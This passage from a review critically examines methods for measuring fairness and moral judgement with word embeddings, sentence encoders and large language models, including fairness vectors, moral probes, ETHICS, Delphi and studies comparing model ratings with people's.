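Izzidien compared it with 188 verbs in GloVe, an embedding trained on 840 billion words and word fragments from the web. The comparison put 89 of 96 "do" verbs on the fair side and 91 of 92 "don't" verbs on the unfair side, for an F1 of 95.7. Replacing "joy" with "joyous" raised this to about 97, as did switching to an embedding trained on Google News.

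These figures are less impressive than they look because of how the verbs were chosen. Izzidien took them from Jentzsch and colleagues, who had searched the Google News embedding for verbs close to pleasant or unpleasant words. The test therefore measured whether one set of pleasant and unpleasant words could recover the verbs that another set had selected, in one case from the same embedding. No panel had judged the verbs fair or unfair, and some hardly describe acts at all. "Gangrene" had the most unfair score, at -0.264, slightly worse than "torture" at -0.253, although gangrene is a misfortune that wrongs nobody.

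Small changes to the wording of the vector can also noticeably change the scores. When "joyous" replaced "joy", "rape" and "torture" moved above "gangrene", and "murder" rose several places. Izzidien found this order more intuitive and asked who should decide on the right wording.

Izzidien also tried short sentences by adding up the embeddings of their main words. Of 18 sentences, 15 fell on the expected side of zero. Some of the scores were odd, though:

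| Words | Score |
|---|---|
| boy help baby happily | 0.098 |
| boy kick baby happily | 0.054 |
| boy help baby | 0.047 |
| footballer help footballer | -0.004 |
| boy kick baby | -0.006 |
| boy kick baby away fire | -0.010 |
| footballer kick footballer | -0.050 |

Happily kicking a baby scored as fairer than helping one. Kicking a baby away from a fire, presumably to save it, scored as slightly less fair than just kicking it. Adding word vectors also ignores word order, so "boy kick baby" and "baby kick boy" must get the same score. Izzidien acknowledged this problem and recommended sentence encoders, which account for order.

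### Five pairs of phrases

Izzidien and colleagues followed that advice in 2022 and made a more serious attempt to base the vector on psychology. Their review of dictator games had pointed to need and legitimacy as reasons for giving, and they argued that both are based on responsibility. If someone relies on me, I have a responsibility to help. If someone has worked for a reward, they have a right to it, and someone else has a responsibility to respect that right.

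They suggest that whether people perceive a responsibility depends in turn on how much the act benefits or harms the recipient, what it does for the wider public, how much joy or pain it involves, and whether reward or punishment follows. They wrote one pair of opposed phrases for responsibility and one for each of these four considerations.

| Factor | Positive phrase | Negative phrase |
|---|---|---|
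| Responsibility | it was very responsible | it was very irresponsible |
| Emotion | it was joyous | it was sad |
| Public benefit | it was beneficial to society | it was not beneficial to society |
| Personal benefit | it was beneficial | it was harmful |
| Consequences | was free to and rewarded | was sent to prison and punished |

Subtracting one member of each pair from the other gives five vectors, *v*₁ to *v*₅, which add up to the fairness vector *v*. The score of a sentence such as "the shopkeeper assisted the customer" is cos(*v*, *s*), where *s* is the sentence's embedding. The sentence counts as fair if its score is positive and unfair if it is negative.

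The sum hides a set of weights. Writing |*v*₁| for the length of *v*₁, the score works out as

cos(*v*, *s*) = [|*v*₁| cos(*v*₁, *s*) + … + |*v*₅| cos(*v*₅, *s*)] / |*v*|

so a pair with a longer difference counts for more. When two phrase embeddings each have length 1 and their similarity is *c*, their difference has length √(2 − 2*c*). That comes to 0.89 for a similarity of 0.6 but only 0.45 for a similarity of 0.9. A pair of phrases that the encoder treats as nearly alike can therefore count half as much as another pair, whatever people think of the factor it stands for. Izzidien and colleagues regard responsibility as the principal factor, but nothing in the arithmetic gives it the largest weight.

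Their second method keeps the five similarities separate. They illustrate it with invented scores for the shopkeeper's sentence of 0.2 for responsibility, 0.1 for emotion, 0.6 for public benefit, 0.3 for consequences and 0.2 for personal benefit. They computed such a list for every test sentence and labelled it "fair" or "unfair". They then compressed the lists with principal component analysis, keeping enough components to preserve 95 percent of the variance. They fitted a logistic regression to some of the labelled sentences and tested it on the rest. The regression learns a weight for each component and converts the weighted total into a probability that a sentence is fair.

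The researchers ran both methods with the Universal Sentence Encoder and with Sentence-BERT, a newer encoder built on BERT. These are the F1 scores:

| Method | Universal Sentence Encoder | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| "It was fair" minus "it was unfair" | 55.2 | not reported |
| Sum of the five pairs | 79.8 | 96.9 |
| Five separate scores, with training | 86.2 | 100 |

The bottom two rows are the best evidence for the view. The sum of five phrase pairs with Sentence-BERT, using no labelled examples, got only six of the 200 sentences wrong. It did far better than the obvious approach of using the words "fair" and "unfair", which suggests that a description of what makes acts fair can be more useful than the word itself. The obvious approach scored "the father murdered the boy" at -0.024 and a sentence about misinforming a customer at -0.087, so it rated misinforming the customer as much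 worse than the murder.

For that approach, Izzidien and colleagues report a precision of 45.0 and a recall of 71.4, but they appear to have swapped the two. It labelled 45 of the 100 fair sentences and 18 of the 100 unfair ones as fair, so its precision is 45/63, or 71.4 percent, and its recall is 45 percent. The F1 is the same either way, but the corrected figures show that the direction from "unfair" to "fair" seldom labelled unfair acts as fair and erred mainly by missing more than half of the fair ones.

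The benefit of training is less certain than the table suggests. Izzidien and colleagues held back about one in seven of the 200 sentences for testing, which would be 29. The trained model's accuracy of 86.2 percent matches 25 correct out of 29. With so few test sentences, that result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 70 to 95 percent. The untrained sum labelled 81.5 percent of all 200 sentences correctly, so it might have done just as well on the same 29.

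Word statistics alone also probably do not explain these results. Both encoders had extra training on pairs of sentences that people had labelled by whether one implied or contradicted the other. The labels did not cover fairness, but they gave the encoders information about meaning beyond which words occur together.

### Kindness and violence

A high score on an easy test means little, and this test leaves out contested cases, as the volunteers' unanimous labels show. The three people who wrote the sentences were all professional men aged between 24 and 44.

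Izzidien and Stillwell printed the full list in an earlier version of the study, and the labels seem to record whether an act is nice rather than fair. Twelve of the unfair sentences use the verb "killed" and ten of the fair ones use "loved". In other unfair sentences, a boy harms, poisons, mutilates or dismembers a baby. In other fair ones, workers savour their food and a painter paints a woman. "The woman picnicked with the man" is labelled fair, and "the lady rejected the man" unfair. Few people would call a picnic fair, except perhaps when comparing it with a harmful act, and hardly anyone thinks that a woman owes a man her acceptance.

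Several items do involve fairness in the ordinary sense: a lawyer bribes a judge, a professor cheats students, a jury convicts the innocent. But the verb or one other word is usually enough to determine the answer. Testing whether a method tracks desert would require pairs of sentences that keep the verb and change who deserves what. Izzidien and colleagues mention a suitable sentence, "The court convicted the criminal", when they explain why programs that measure sentiment can go wrong, but it isn't on the printed list. Without such pairs, a method could get a nearly perfect score by learning that people approve of love and disapprove of killing.

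The researchers considered whether their vector was just a sentiment detector. Across the 200 sentences, its scores correlated at 0.66 with those of VADER, the word-list program that misjudged the convicted innocent, and at 0.62 with those of a program based on RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. They concluded that the vector captures something beyond sentiment, and gave examples where it did better than VADER. For instance, VADER scored "the manager helped the bullied" at -0.62, while the vector scored it at +0.13.

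The correlations leave more than half of the variation in the scores unexplained, but the unexplained part may have nothing to do with fairness. VADER gives "the man scratched the baby" a score of zero because none of the words is on its list. A better sentiment detector would disagree with VADER about that sentence too. Rerunning the test with "it was good" and "it was bad" in place of the five pairs would be more informative. If that did equally well, the psychology would have contributed nothing to the result. Izzidien and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

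### Five factors or one

The vector might sort sentences well without representing the factors. The review stressed need and legitimacy, yet no phrase pair mentions either. The researchers answer that responsibility covers both, but "it was very responsible" usually means that someone acted sensibly. Someone can act sensibly whether or not anyone was in need or had earned a reward, for example when giving a bonus to the wrong worker.

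The individual pairs also did poorly in a trial with 18 fair and 18 unfair sentences from the list. The responsibility pair put 11 of the 18 unfair sentences on the responsible side, and the consequences pair put most of the fair sentences on the side of prison and punishment. The sum did much better, so the pairs' errors must have offset one another. This makes it hard to read the responsibility score as a measure of how responsible an act was.

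Principal component analysis raises further doubt about whether the five scores measure different things. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the leading component accounted for 56 percent of the variance in the scores, and the next three accounted for 18, 15 and 8 percent. With Sentence-BERT, the leading component accounted for 97 percent, so the five scores rose and fell almost together, as if they all measured a single scale from bad to good. Since the researchers kept just enough components to preserve 95 percent of the variance, the classifier that scored 100 would have worked from one number per sentence.

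The scores overlap partly because of the sentences tested, since killing someone is at once harmful, sad, irresponsible and punishable. More varied acts, such as a painful but deserved punishment or a pleasant but undeserved favour, might separate the scores. But the older encoder produced more varied scores from the same sentences. The supposed factors were hardest to tell apart in the encoder that came closest to people's verdicts.

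Negation is another source of error. As noted earlier, the Universal Sentence Encoder places "responsible" closer to "not responsible" than to "irresponsible". Izzidien and Stillwell found the same order with different figures, 0.89 and 0.65. The encoder seems to respond to the shared word more than to the reversal of meaning. The phrases in the public-benefit pair differ only by "not", so subtracting one from the other may give a vector that reflects negation as much as society.

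Adding factors together has a more general problem. In a sum, harm always counts against an act. But people accept some harms, such as the punishment of a guilty person, and object to some benefits, such as a prize for a cheat. A sum can get these cases right only if the encoder has already combined the words, so that the embeddings of "the court convicted the criminal" and "the jury convicted the innocent" differ in the right way. Modern encoders can do this because they adjust the representation of each word to the words around it. But then the difficult part of the judgement would happen in the encoder, and the list of factors would not explain how.

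Izzidien and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They said they had not produced a validated measure of fairness and did not claim to measure any specific kind, such as fairness in outcomes. They accepted that other factors matter, giving guilt as an example, but replied that people feel guilt only when they perceive harm or loss, which the vector already covers. Further pairs could also go into the sum. They would have preferred to derive the phrases from the text instead of choosing them by hand. They warned that prejudice in the text could affect the scores, and they called for a test on thousands of sentences.

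Their main defence of the method was that users can inspect it. A user can see which five pairs produced a score, whereas a classifier trained directly on embeddings might use any feature. This advantage depends on the labels being accurate. If the score for "responsibility" mostly reflects general pleasantness, an explanation in terms of responsibility will mislead the user.

Izzidien and colleagues also conceded that the five vectors overlap in meaning. As a remedy, they proposed to treat the vectors as the axes of a smaller space and to write each sentence *t* as

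*t* = α*v*₁ + β*v*₂ + γ*v*₃ + δ*v*₄ + ε*v*₅ + *o*

where *o* is whatever the five vectors cannot express. The five coefficients would separate the contributions of the factors better than five overlapping similarities do. They could not supply a factor that none of the pairs describes, though, and need would still be part of *o*.

### Larger models

Both of these encoders are small by present standards, and a larger model might represent fairness in more detail. *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (Fitz, 2023) examines embeddings based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which have 1,536 numbers per sentence. Fitz, a co-author of the 2022 study, reused its fair and unfair sentences and its five phrase pairs.

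To visualize the embeddings as a map, Fitz first scored each sentence on the fairness direction and divided the range of scores into overlapping slices. Within each slice, an algorithm grouped sentences whose full embeddings lay close together. Each group became a dot on the map, and a line joined two dots if their groups shared a sentence. The map separated into a fair part and an unfair part. Fitz concluded that GPT-based models develop a moral dimension and acquire an understanding of fairness during training.

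Much of this separation comes from the method. A sentence that scores -0.3 and one that scores +0.3 are never in the same slice, so they can't share a dot, however similar their full embeddings are. The map would run from low to high scores whatever the direction measured. If Fitz had sorted the sentences by length, the map would also have put short and long ones at opposite ends.

Sorting alone does not create a gap in the middle, but one will tend to appear if few sentences score near zero, which is likely when the list contrasts love with murder. Whether a gap appears also depends on the number of slices and how much they overlap, and Fitz reports neither. The descriptions of the gap are also inconsistent. In the text, the two parts have no line between them, but in a caption, a single cluster of ambiguous sentences links them.

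Fitz coloured the map once by the fairness score and once by people's labels, and the two versions looked much alike. The method does not guarantee this match, so it is evidence that the five pairs also sort these sentences well in a larger model's embeddings, as they did with Sentence-BERT. It is little evidence about the shape of the space. One could study that by grouping the sentences without sorting them first, or by sorting them along a random direction and checking whether the map still splits.

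*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used a method that can distinguish one moral dimension from several. The categories came from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. According to the theory, people's moral judgements draw on a handful of innate concerns, each with an opposite: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, and, added later, liberty and oppression. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups. Surveys in many cultures support this division, and it helps to predict people's politics. Other psychologists divide morality differently, for example into seven kinds of cooperation.

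Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of the six foundations on open models from the research institute Ai2. These models were trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and 8 for testing. One sentence in each pair raised a moral issue, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, wrote the candidate pairs from examples supplied by hand.

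Each of the six moral probes separates moral sentences from neutral ones along a direction. Cosines close to 1 between these directions would mean that the model has a single detector for moral content, while cosines close to 0 would mean that the directions are unrelated. In a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the average cosine was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes for non-moral features such as tense, topic and sentiment. The moral directions were therefore distinct but related.

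This supports the view better than any of the fairness vectors do, because nobody built the relationship into the test. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral features with one shared set of neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53, because the probes all learned to recognise that shared set. Using neutral twins prevents this, but the moral directions might still resemble one another because moral sentences are emotional. Reblitz-Richardson describes a control that would settle the question, using emotional but non-moral sentences with neutral twins, but did not run it.

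The directions gave no sign of the grouping that moral foundations theory predicts. Fairness had a cosine of 0.29 with both loyalty and authority, compared with 0.26 with care and 0.24 with liberty, the two foundations the theory groups it with. In most layers of the network, the method grouped care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. These differences are small, and the test for grouping was very weak. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match with the theory would have produced a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold for significance. The result is therefore weak evidence against the theory, or against the idea that models might reflect it.

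Small samples also limit the other findings. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable values and only 64 training sentences. The probes were almost always right, but each was tested on only 16 sentences, and even a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79 percent. Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes 200 times on resampled data to see how much the directions depended on the choice of sentences. In the smaller model, the directions were reasonably stable beyond the early layers. In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, the fairness direction was the least stable, reaching the stability threshold in only 7 of 32 layers. All the models came from one family, so results may differ for other families.

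Another experiment tests whether factors simply add together. Reblitz-Richardson collected 300 dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, and trained a probe for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. If a dilemma were just the sum of its two concerns, the direction found by the pair's probe would lie in the plane spanned by the directions for the two foundations. On average, only about 12 percent of its squared length did, at the best layer for each pair. The two concerns do contribute, since the figure for planes spanned by unrelated foundations was 4 percent. Some of the rest probably reflects style, because the dilemmas are short stories and the single-foundation sentences are plain statements.

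The probe for fairness is also limited to separating sentences that raise an issue of fairness from neutral ones; it does not separate fair acts from unfair ones. Because it treats fairness as a single category, it could classify every test sentence correctly even if the model it probes did not distinguish a worker who needs a bonus from one who has earned it.

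## The view that large models predict people's judgements well

For predicting people's judgements, it doesn't matter whether a model separates need from desert internally, as long as its answers match theirs. Many researchers think that scale and labelled judgements can solve most of this problem. Training on a vast amount of text gives a model general knowledge of how people live and what they object to, and labelled examples then train it to predict how they judge particular acts. On this view, nobody has to list the factors behind these judgements, because a model will learn whatever it needs as it learns to predict enough verdicts.

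Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, added a practical reason for trying to teach machines morality. Software already makes decisions with moral consequences, such as when it screens job applicants or drives cars, while people still disagree about moral theory. Their system, Delphi, follows a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which is to collect many people's judgements of many cases and look for patterns in them. Rawls never carried it out, but crowdsourcing can now supply the judgements and a neural network can find the patterns.

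Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for learning from cases in the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. The first is that machines have trouble applying abstract rules that conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. The second is that developers who choose the principles build their own values into the system, and they have less to decide if it learns from a large collection of other people's judgements.

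### Reasons for unequal treatment

The best-known early test of this approach is ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing models on basic moral concepts, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). About 27,000 of the examples concern justice, which the researchers divide into impartiality (treating similar cases alike) and desert (giving people what they deserve).

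For an impartiality item, a paid online worker described how a character usually treats somebody, then wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for treating that person differently. In an invented example, Lena usually gives Sam a lift to work but didn't today. "Sam was on holiday" would be a reasonable explanation, and "Sam was wearing a green jumper" would be an unreasonable one. The model has to label each explanation as reasonable or unreasonable.

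For a desert item, a worker wrote four claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z" that differed by only a few words. For instance, "Priya deserves a refund because her new kettle leaks" would be reasonable, but "because her new kettle is blue" would not. The fairness vectors were never tested on sentences like these, where the grounds for the claim change but most of the wording stays the same.

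A "reasonable" claim here is one that an impartial observer could imagine an ordinary person making. The justice items therefore test whether a model recognises good reasons, which is closer to testing the factors than most verdict tests are. However, other workers relabelled the items and the researchers removed those on which people disagreed, so the dataset covers only clear cases. It could not have included the question of whether a factory should pass on its savings to customers, which split the Canadian respondents almost evenly.

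Hendrycks and colleagues gave a model credit only if it labelled all the related items in a group correctly. With four items to a group, guessing succeeds (1/2)⁴ or about 6.3 percent of the time. For the hard test, they filtered the items to remove superficial cues. These are the percentages of groups that each model got right:

| Model | Test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Averaged word vectors | 10.3 | 6.6 |
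| GPT-3 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| BERT-base | 26.0 | 7.6 |
| BERT-large | 32.7 | 11.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.7 | 38.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 59.9 | 38.2 |

The strict scoring understates how well the models labelled individual items. If a model's errors were independent, it would need to label 88 percent of individual items correctly to get 59.9 percent of groups right, and 79 percent to get 38.2 percent of groups right.

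Averaged word vectors did little better than guessing, even after training on labelled examples, which counts against the view that word statistics are enough. The vectors came from GloVe, the same embedding Izzidien used to sort verbs almost perfectly. Averaging ignores word order, and a desert item uses nearly the same words whether its claim is reasonable or not.

The other rows support the case for scale only in part, because in 2020 labelled examples mattered more than size. BERT-large did better than the smaller BERT-base, and RoBERTa-large, which learned from about ten times as much text as BERT-large, did much better still. But GPT-3, by far the largest model in the table with 175 billion parameters, scored only 15.2. The researchers had shown it a few examples in its prompt, whereas they had trained the BERT family on thousands.

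These scores are old and give little evidence of what current models can do. More recently, Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on just 100 examples from each part of ETHICS. It did better than the two models it was built on in every part, including justice, so general moral training seems to help with questions of desert and impartiality.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether models could predict when people would disagree. They collected about 1,000 stories that had split the users of an online forum over who was in the wrong. Given one contested story and one clear story, a good model should be less certain about the contested one. ALBERT-xxlarge, which had the best justice scores, was less certain about the contested story 56 percent of the time and RoBERTa-large 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model could therefore predict the majority's verdict fairly well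 without being able to predict how large the majority was.

### A bank of 1.7 million judgements

Delphi's developers used far more labelled examples. They compiled the Commonsense Norm Bank, about 1.7 million judgements made mostly by educated white Americans. Roughly 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a dataset about everyday conduct. The rest came from short moral stories, remarks that express social prejudice, and the everyday-morality part of ETHICS.

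The bank contains fewer separate human verdicts than its size suggests, because the developers used automatic rules to generate some entries from others. For example, they turned the statement that it is kind to protect other people's feelings into its opposite, that doing so is rude. They stored both, with an answer agreeing with the first and an answer disagreeing with the second. They also turned statements into questions and varied spelling and punctuation so that Delphi could handle the different ways people write.

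Delphi's training had three stages. First, Google trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on general text. Three of Delphi's future developers and another researcher then trained T5 further on common-sense questions, producing a model called UNICORN. A model needs common sense to judge, for instance, whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. Finally, Jiang and colleagues trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. The resulting system classifies an act as good, bad or a matter of discretion, and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude".

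Delphi was 92.8 percent accurate on 1,000 cases it had not seen in training, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4 and 60.2 percent for GPT-3. Delphi's developers concluded that general training does not give language models enough moral sense, and that machines need explicit moral textbooks.

Their own results weaken this conclusion. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 60.2 to 82.8 percent when its prompt included examples from the bank, so much of its shortfall came from not knowing what kind of answer the test expected. GPT-4 had no such examples. Delphi reached 86.9 percent with only 0.1 percent of its training data, fewer than 2,000 examples, and the rest of the data added only about six points. Most of what Delphi needed must have been in the model before the moral training began, which supports the case for scale more than the case for moral training data.

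The 92.8 percent is the share of Delphi's answers that a majority of three crowdworkers judged plausible. This differs slightly from the share that match stored labels, because more than one answer to the same question can be plausible. When the developers scored answers automatically, they counted "good" and "a matter of discretion" as the same class, so a model would not be marked down for praising an act that people merely tolerate. This matters for fairness because much of what sellers and employers do is acceptable but not admirable.

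### Small changes of context

Delphi's supporters put more weight on how it handles context, since a program that judged acts by their verbs would fail here. These are some of its answers:

| Act | Answer | The act with a change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a bear to save a child | okay | Killing a bear to please a child | wrong |
| Throwing a ball | okay | Throwing a metal ball | dangerous |
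| Driving a friend to the airport in the morning | considerate | Driving a friend there without bringing your licence | irresponsible |
| Riding on someone's coat-tails as you learn the ropes | okay | Riding on someone's coat-tails as you take the credit | wrong |

The last row is about what people deserve. In both versions someone benefits from another person's work, but in the second they also claim a reward that belongs to that person. "Take the credit" isn't an unpleasant phrase in itself, so Delphi can't have got this answer from the emotional tone of the words alone.

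Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this kind. When a detail changed people's judgement of an act, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction, and it moved by the right amount in 74.5 percent of cases. For example, if a detail changed people's judgement from bad to tolerable but changed Delphi's from bad to good, Delphi's judgement would have moved in the right direction but too far.

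This is stronger evidence than accuracy on the Norm Bank, because the situations came from outside it. But the developers chose the situations themselves, and most of the details involve a familiar consideration such as danger, illness or an emergency. Reworded scenarios, in which a few changed letters or words alter the meaning of an established test item, are a more demanding test.

### Errors that the developers concede

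Delphi's developers tested it for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which produced 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of the statements overall, and with about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people.

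When the statements said that people *should* have these rights, Delphi's answers disagreed with only 0.2 percent of them. The first wording can be read as a claim about how the world is, and homeless people often cannot exercise rights they have on paper. Text records both how people are treated and how others think they ought to be treated, and a model trained on it can fail to separate the two. If someone asks such a model whether a wage is fair, the answer might reflect only whether the wage is usual.

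Delphi also makes mistakes that people rarely make. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes its developers as saying that it has trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light, which being in a hurry should never excuse. The developers say it also has trouble with unusual combinations, such as genocide that creates jobs, where a person would see at once that the benefit is trivial beside the harm. Hardly anyone writes about such trade-offs, so Delphi had few examples to learn from in the Norm Bank.

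To reduce these errors, the developers built a second system that reintroduces written rules. It splits an act into parts, collects Delphi's judgements of the parts and of several paraphrases, and adds judgements based on ten rules such as "do not kill". It then searches for the largest consistent set of judgements, giving extra weight to Delphi's judgement of the original act, and takes a majority vote among them. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on difficult questions that the public had put to Delphi and fell by 2 points on ordinary ones.

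Rawls argued for a similar correction in 1971, saying that principles of justice should guide the patterns found in people's judgements because those judgements may contain shared prejudices. This correction is sensible for a system meant to behave well, but it would make a forecast of lay fairness judgements less accurate by removing prejudices that people really have. Delphi's developers say it is not ready to guide anyone's ethical decisions.

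### From labels to ratings

Labels such as "wrong" don't show how bad people think an act is. Most people would call both lying and murder wrong but consider murder worse. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues therefore asked text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, to rate 464 scenarios on a scale from very immoral to very moral. The scenarios came from five published papers and included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving somebody from a car.

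This study found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's average ratings. The researchers first showed the model 16 other scenarios as examples, and checked that it hadn't simply memorised the published results. In one of the five sets, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for men and women and for different age groups. GPT-3.5 also did better than Delphi, although it hadn't been trained specifically on moral judgements. The comparison favours GPT-3.5 because Delphi's three classes fit a graded scale poorly, but it shows that the ranking of the two systems depends on the test.

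Dillion and colleagues had expected the model to do badly. They suggest it did better because moral judgements depend heavily on whether an act was intentional, caused damage and had a vulnerable victim, and a description usually makes these features obvious. The model was less accurate where intuitions conflict. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

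The range of scenarios matters too. Suppose people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a model's ratings equal people's plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is then

1.5 / √(1.5² + 0.5²) = 0.95

If the researchers kept only scenarios of middling seriousness, so that people's ratings varied by just 0.5, the same errors would produce a correlation of

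0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71

Most disputes about fairness concern actions of similar moral weight. A model that ranks saving a life above stealing a parking space may still be unable to predict which of two wage cuts people would find fairer.

The researchers were cautious about their result, which they called "just one anecdote". They thought models might help to try out questions or draft hypotheses, but not replace people. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, replied that human subjects are indispensable in various ways. Marcel Binz and colleagues have made a bolder claim about Centaur, which they made by training an open model with 70 billion parameters on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. They say it can predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. *Large Language Models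 Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes Centaur and disputes this claim with reworded scenarios.

### Advice that people approve of

Researchers have also studied whether people like what models say about moral questions. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) ran two such studies, reported in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* and described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In one, 501 American adults rated explanations of moral judgements, some written by GPT-3.5-turbo and some by other people. They rated the model's explanations as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful.

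In the other study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from readers of the *New York Times*. Some of the advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and some from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the newspaper's column The Ethicist. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice slightly higher overall, though not on nuance. Similarly, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people.

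Results like these show that people approve of a model's answers, which is different from showing that the model predicts their judgements. A prediction test compares the model's output with verdicts people gave independently. In an approval test, people read the model's answer first, and it may change their minds. Suppose a model generates an argument that the higher price for snow shovels is fair because it leaves some for those who need them most. Readers who would have called the price unfair may find this thoughtful and rate it highly, even though the model failed to predict their judgement. A bare forecast that 82 percent will object might be exactly right but get a low rating as moral advice.

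Approval also depends on style. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah did. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the business professor Christian Terwiesch says the appeal of advice is hard to separate from its delivery. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this objection to Aharoni's study, in which undergraduates wrote the human answers. *A moral Turing test* likewise traces people's agreement with moral judgements partly to wording, such as signs of formal reasoning and mentions of costs and benefits.

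One remedy is to make the styles more alike. The pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, then asked people whose advice was more useful. This makes the comparison between advisers fairer, but the study still measures what people think of an answer after reading it.

### Gaps behind a high correlation

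Matthew Grizzard's team looked at the size of the prediction errors made by two models, GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the model that had produced the correlation of 0.95. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but clearly differed from them on 52 of 60 situations. According to Ohio State University, the models exaggerated good and bad acts and also rated neutral acts too favourably.

The finding is compatible with the correlation of 0.95, which ignores the size of the ratings, but it limits how the model can be used. A researcher can probably rely on the model to predict which of two very different acts people will consider worse, but not whether they will find an act acceptable at all, because the model may rate a neutral act as good.

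The models' narrow use of the scale is less of a flaw than it seems, because people's ratings were averaged. Those averages took 57 different values, against nine and 16 for the models, but an average of many ratings naturally falls between the points of the scale. One person using a nine-point scale could give at most nine different scores. Averaging many answers from the model as well would be fairer, but it might not help much, since GPT-4 often gave the same answer 100 times in a row when Horton and colleagues asked it about snow shovels.

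Published tests also tend to use older models. Ohio State announced these results in January 2026, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and text-davinci-003 from 2022. Much stronger models released since then may well predict the same ratings better, so the 52 gaps do not set a limit on how accurate predictions can be. They still show which figures a test of a newer model should report besides the correlation.

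### Recalibrating the scale

A defender of prediction can reply that exaggerated ratings are easy to correct. Researchers could collect human ratings for some of the acts, fit a line such as

people's rating = *a* + *b* × model's rating

and use it to adjust the model's other ratings. In the earlier example of a model that rates three acts at twice people's values, *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5 remove the error completely. A curve could also correct a model that rates neutral acts too favourably, as long as it still ranks them between the bad acts and the good ones.

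This reply counts against Grizzard's main finding, because errors that follow a regular pattern are poor evidence of how much a model has learned. But recalibrating with the best straight line still leaves errors with a standard deviation of *s*√(1 − *r*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of people's ratings and *r* is the correlation. In the example with random errors of 0.5 points, *s* is 1.5 and *r* is 0.95, so recalibration only reduces the typical error from 0.5 to 0.47.

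Recalibration cannot separate acts that the model scores the same. If people rate one act -1.5 and another -3.5, and the model rates both -3, any formula that uses only the model's rating must give both the same corrected value. The best compromise is -2.5, which is one point off for each. Ohio State reports that the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

Nor can a general correction repair a judgement that goes the wrong way. The self-driving-car dilemmas in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* provide an example. The last column of this table subtracts 0.3 from each of the GPT-4 models' preferences, which is about how much they exaggerate most of them:

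| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 models | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | 0.6 | over 0.9 | over 0.6 |
| Larger groups over smaller ones | 0.6 | over 0.9 | over 0.6 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| People who obey the law | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fit people over overweight people | 0.2 | -0.1 | -0.4 |

The correction works well for the first five preferences but makes the sixth worse, because there the models slightly favoured the people whom humans were less inclined to spare. Dividing every preference by the same number would not work either, because the models' preference is about one and a half times as strong as people's for humans over animals and five times as strong for pedestrians over passengers. It also would not reverse the direction of the sixth preference.

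Researchers could fit a separate correction for each topic, which would repair the sixth preference too. But they would need human answers on every topic, and the more corrections they fit, the more the accuracy would come from the human data instead of the model. Different populations would also need separate corrections. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that language models overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of non-Western ones, so lowering all the estimates to correct the Western ones would make the non-Western ones worse.

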